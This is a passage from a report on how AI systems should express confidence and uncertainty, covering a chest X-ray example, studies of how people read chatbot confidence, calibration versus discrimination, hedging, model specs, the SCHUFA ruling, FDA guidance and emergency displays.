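Suppose the hospital has calibrated the chest program on its own emergency patients. It has also replaced the supplier's cut-off of 50% with its own cut-off of 10%, because it considers a missed nodule nine times as bad as an unnecessary scan. The woman's estimate is still 30%. A radiologist could receive this message:

> The estimated chance of a nodule in the upper right lung is about 30%, which is above this hospital's follow-up cut-off of 10%. This estimate is based only on this X-ray, without earlier images or smoking history. Other findings were not assessed.

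The estimate lets the radiologist adjust for the smoking history, and the location lets them check the image. Mentioning the missing information prompts them to look for it and makes them less likely to count it twice. The message leaves out "positive" because the word would add nothing to the estimate and the cut-off. Although the cut-off may still be read as an instruction to order a scan, the message doesn't give one explicitly, because the radiologist may know something that changes the decision and could fear blame for overruling an instruction.

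A program needs the same information in fields that it can read separately.

| Field | Value | Reason for keeping it separate |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | lung nodule | Prevents a later program from reading the result as a verdict on the whole X-ray |
| Status | complete | Distinguishes a low estimate from a missing one |
| Estimate | 0.30, calibrated probability | Lets the next program use its own cut-off or combine results |
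| Cut-off | 0.10, set by the radiology department | Shows which rule produced the label |
| Label | above cut-off | Allows simple sorting and searching |
| Model version | 4.2 | Lets the hospital find results from before an update |
| Input | chest X-ray 1187 | Helps prevent two reports on one image from counting as separate evidence |

If the image is unreadable, the estimate should be empty. Storing 0 instead would put the patient at the bottom of the queue with everyone whose lungs look clear. Keeping the estimate, and not just the label "negative", also lets the hospital correct a bad cut-off later. If it had used 0.50 for a year when it should have used 0.10, it could search for everyone who scored between the two and call them back.

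The version matters because an update can change the meaning of a score, as happened in the UK breast screening programme. Brady and colleagues recommend monitoring AI tools for changes in accuracy after a hospital starts using them.

The woman herself could receive a letter from her doctor:

> A computer program checked your chest X-ray for small spots on the lung. It estimated a 30% chance that you have one, which is higher than the 10% average for patients here. Most of these spots are harmless, but a few are early cancers, so I recommend a CT scan. The program did not look for other causes of your cough.

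The letter avoids "positive" and "abnormal" because these labels changed women's interest in amniocentesis even when the women knew the exact risk. "Higher than the 10% average" helps someone who can read a percentage but doesn't know whether 30% is a lot. In Sinayev and colleagues' experiment on side effects, people also understood the information best when they were given percentages with short descriptions. Unlike the radiologist's message, the letter contains a recommendation, because a doctor has already weighed the other evidence and most patients can't choose a cut-off for themselves. The letter's last sentence is included because the patient came to the hospital with a cough, and a scan that finds no nodule won't explain it.

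A hospital should test these proposed messages on its own readers. When Tang and colleagues added a confidence score to the text on a chest X-ray display, the benefit of the text disappeared, so the radiologist's message could be worse than a shorter one.

### How people read a chatbot's confidence

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people can judge from a language model's wording how likely it is to be right. In the first experiment, 122 people in the United States read answers with explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. The study compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, which was calculated from its token probabilities and not shown to participants.

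The table gives the chance that a random correct answer received a higher confidence rating than a random wrong one. Guessing would score 0.50.

| Model | Its internal confidence | People reading its explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models computed useful information about their own reliability, but very little of it reached the reader. People also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. The study deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. The overestimate would probably be smaller for ordinary questions, and all three models are now old.

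In a second experiment, with 179 people, the explanations began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", regardless of the model's internal confidence. People believed these phrases and adjusted their estimates accordingly. They also trusted long explanations more than short ones, although the length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored 0.54 on this with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and the phrase.

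Steyvers and colleagues then selected the ratings where the phrase happened to match the model's internal confidence. In this subset, people's estimates were closer to the model's true accuracy and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. This only simulates an honest chatbot, since nobody in the experiment used one that consistently matched its wording to its confidence. People might judge such a chatbot's accuracy better still, because they could learn what its phrases meant.

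Recent models still state confidence that readers can't rely on, as with ChatGPT-5 on the law school questions and the small judges that Afrin and Shihab tested. Prompts may contribute, since *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) warns of overconfidence when a model is told to play an expert, a common instruction in commercial chatbots.

### Why calibration isn't enough

Suppose two perfectly calibrated programs each answer 100 questions and get 60 right. The first gives every answer a confidence of 60%. The second gives 60 of its answers a confidence of 90%, and 54 of those are right. It gives the other 40 a confidence of 15%, and 6 of those are right.

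Someone who would get 55% right alone should accept every answer from the first program, and will score 60. With the second, they can accept the 60 confident answers and use their own judgement on the rest. If they are right on 55% of those too, they score 76, with 54 from the confident answers and 22 from their own. Recalibrating the first program can't raise its user's score to 76, because the program gives every answer the same confidence. It lacks discrimination, the ability to give correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

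Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested this with 110 people who watched coloured dots move down a screen and judged which colour was most common. Each person then saw the answer and confidence of one of five simulated AIs, and could change their own answer. The second column uses the same measure as the chatbot table.

| AI's accuracy | AI's discrimination | People's accuracy before advice | After advice |
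|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

People did better with more discriminating AIs, even when the AIs were equally accurate. The AI in the last row was less accurate than the others and no more accurate than its users, but those users did significantly better than people who used any of the first three AIs. It almost always gave its mistakes low confidence, so people knew when to ignore it.

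Participants didn't use the information perfectly. By Li and Steyvers's formula, an ideal user who was right 53% of the time alone would reach about 82% with the AI in the fourth row, but participants averaged 78%. They also saw the correct answer after each of 100 trials, which gave them an unusually good chance to learn what the confidence scores meant. People who ask a chatbot for medical or legal advice rarely get such feedback.

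Discrimination wouldn't matter to someone who has to choose an answer, knows nothing about the subject and has nobody else to ask, because they should accept every answer whatever its confidence. Discrimination becomes valuable when they can look up the doubtful answers or leave the question open.

### Hedging that carries information

A chatbot that adds "I may be wrong" to every answer gives its users no way to tell which answers to check. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) point out in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that uniform hedging can match a model's overall error rate and still be useless for any particular answer.

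Refusing to answer doubtful questions also means withholding many correct answers. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time and has discrimination of 0.71. To cut its error rate to 5%, it would have to withhold 52% of its correct answers. With discrimination of 0.85, it would still withhold about 28%, and the share falls below 5% only at 0.95 or higher. Published discrimination scores for realistic factual questions are mostly between 0.70 and 0.85.

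Proponents of "faithful uncertainty" argue that a model should give doubtful answers with hedges that reflect its internal uncertainty about each one. It should express doubt if it would give conflicting answers when asked the same question again, and it can sound sure if its answer would stay the same. They argue that this is easier to achieve than perfect accuracy because the model's words have to match only its own internal state, not the outside world.

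That is also its main weakness. A model that gives the same wrong date 20 times out of 20 can faithfully write "I am sure". Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and accept that only more knowledge will fix them. But a reader takes "I am sure" as evidence about the date, not about what the model would write if asked again, so developers still need to check how many of the answers a model marks as certain are right.

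Telling users why the chatbot is unsure can be as useful as telling them how unsure it is. A user who reads "It depends which Dr Lee you mean" can clarify the question, while one who reads "I don't know where Dr Lee works" can try another source. A percentage would not distinguish the two cases. In a long answer, the chatbot can flag only the date or line of code that needs checking, which partly answers the complaint that users find hedging annoying.

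Training a model to hedge well is difficult. A fixed set of training examples might teach the model to write "I don't know" about a fact it knows. The model might also learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question mentions something obscure. Yona and colleagues cite evidence that training models to follow instructions tends to make them more overconfident. They also cite studies in which models that reason before answering express their confidence better, even though such models made more factual errors in other studies.

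### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026 and used in training, asks them to acknowledge uncertainty when it is relevant and to avoid conveying more or less confidence than they have. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how its models should behave. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, lists "Express uncertainty" as a guideline, which ranks below the rule against lying and is the kind of default that context or a user's wishes can override most easily.

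The first *Model Spec*, from 2024, ranked the possible outcomes. A confident right answer was best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The ranking doesn't determine when a model should hedge, because that depends on how much better each outcome is than the next. Suppose the five outcomes are worth 10, 8, 0, −5 and −20 points. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected values are

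confident answer: 10p − 20(1 − p) = 30p − 20

hedged answer: 8p − 5(1 − p) = 13p − 5

and zero for no answer. The model should stay silent below 38%, hedge between 38% and 88%, and answer plainly above that. If a confident mistake costs 50 points instead of 20, as it might for a question about drug doses, the upper limit rises to 96%.

"I am sure" is a category label with a cut-off, and the user usually knows neither the cut-off nor the values behind it. For a question with serious consequences, the user can ask for a probability, but the probability is only as reliable as the model's calibration.

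A written norm doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. *SpecEval* (2025) used language models as judges to score how well 16 models followed such documents. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored an average of 84% on Anthropic's constitution of the time, and GPT-4.1 scored 79% on OpenAI's *Model Spec*. These averages cover many kinds of behaviour, so a model could score well and still express uncertainty badly, and the models tested are now out of date. OpenAI now publishes its own tests, which Guo and Wolfe (2026) describe in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*. They acknowledge that the company is still bringing its systems closer to the *Model Spec*.

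### When a probability counts as a decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union has rejected a version of the argument that a supplier can leave responsibility for a decision with the customer by calling its output an "estimate". The December 2023 ruling concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21).

SCHUFA scores how likely a person is to repay a debt and sells the score to lenders. After a lender refused someone a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. The agency supplied the score and a general outline of its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only provided information and that the lenders made the decisions.

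EU data protection law restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. The court held that calculating the score was itself such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led to a refusal. The judges were also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have to ask the lender for an explanation, and the lender generally doesn't know how the agency calculated the score.

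SCHUFA's output was already a probability, the form that this report has mostly recommended. The name made no difference because the lenders treated a low number as a refusal. A supplier that wants to know whether its "estimate" works as a decision therefore has to check how its customers use it. If they almost never depart from the score, even when they have other evidence, better wording has not given people a real chance to use their judgement. The court didn't specify how strongly a customer must rely on a score, so it is uncertain how the ruling applies when a person sometimes overrules the score.

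The US guidance on clinical software puts more weight on what the software is for and which data it uses. The 2022 version classed a risk score for a specific disease as a specific output, so the software could not qualify for exemption from regulation as a medical device. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* notes that the 2026 version drops this statement. Software that gives only one recommendation still fails the test for exemption, but the FDA does not intend to enforce its requirements if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other conditions. The agency could withdraw this leniency later. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the guidance doesn't explain how a developer should judge what is clinically appropriate.

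The FDA's examples show how little the wording matters. Software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems from blood pressure, smoking and similar data can qualify for the leniency, but not if it predicts the risk for the next 24 hours, because a doctor may not have time to review the basis for the prediction. Software that summarises a radiologist's written findings and suggests a diagnosis can also qualify, unless it analyses the image itself. Software that gives recommendations directly to patients is a device, so the letter to the woman with the cough would raise further regulatory questions if the program sent it without a doctor's involvement.

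Offering a ranked list of diagnoses or treatments can help software avoid regulation when a single recommendation would not. The radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' study followed wrong advice most often when it came as a list, so this format may be no safer for patients, even though it seems to leave more to the doctor's judgement.

### When someone has to act at once

A surgeon treating a badly injured child has no time to study an estimate, a cut-off and a list of missing data. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested displays for this situation with 35 surgeons, physicians and other emergency staff. Participants listened to 12 simulated cases under time pressure and decided whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. They had no AI, a display that organised the patient's information, or the same kind of display followed by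 an estimated risk and a recommendation, which was wrong a quarter of the time.

People made significantly more correct decisions with the recommendation display than without AI, and took no longer. In borderline cases, the odds of a correct decision were 2.2 times as high. The display that only organised information brought no significant improvement over working without AI, which seems to favour giving busy people an instruction.

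However, the two AI displays didn't differ significantly from each other. In about a third of the decisions with the recommendation display, participants had moved on before the recommendation appeared. Final answers chosen before the end of the case description were correct 64% of the time with the recommendation display and 55% with the information display, although neither had yet shown a recommendation. Part of this gap may be chance, and part may arise because anyone who corrected an early mistake after seeing the recommendation counted as having answered later. The recommendation also appeared together with an estimated risk, so the experiment can't show which of the two helped.

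In an emergency, it still makes sense to put the action first, as in "Consider transfusion: estimated need 80%", and to record the cut-off and any missing data for later review. The number takes a second to read and shows whether the decision is close or obvious. "Consider" allows the team to weigh information the software doesn't have, though a single word may not do much to reassure them. Some participants worried that ignoring the AI could cause distrust within the team or legal trouble, and one said that a junior doctor might be afraid to go against it. A hospital that wants its staff to overrule bad advice would have to address that fear in its policies as well as on the screen.

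The FDA regards urgency as a reason for more oversight. Faruq and Deoras explain that automation bias increases when people have no time to consider other information, and that it includes failing to act because the software did not prompt them. An emergency display should therefore show clearly when the software has not assessed the need for transfusion, so that nobody mistakes an empty space for "no transfusion needed".
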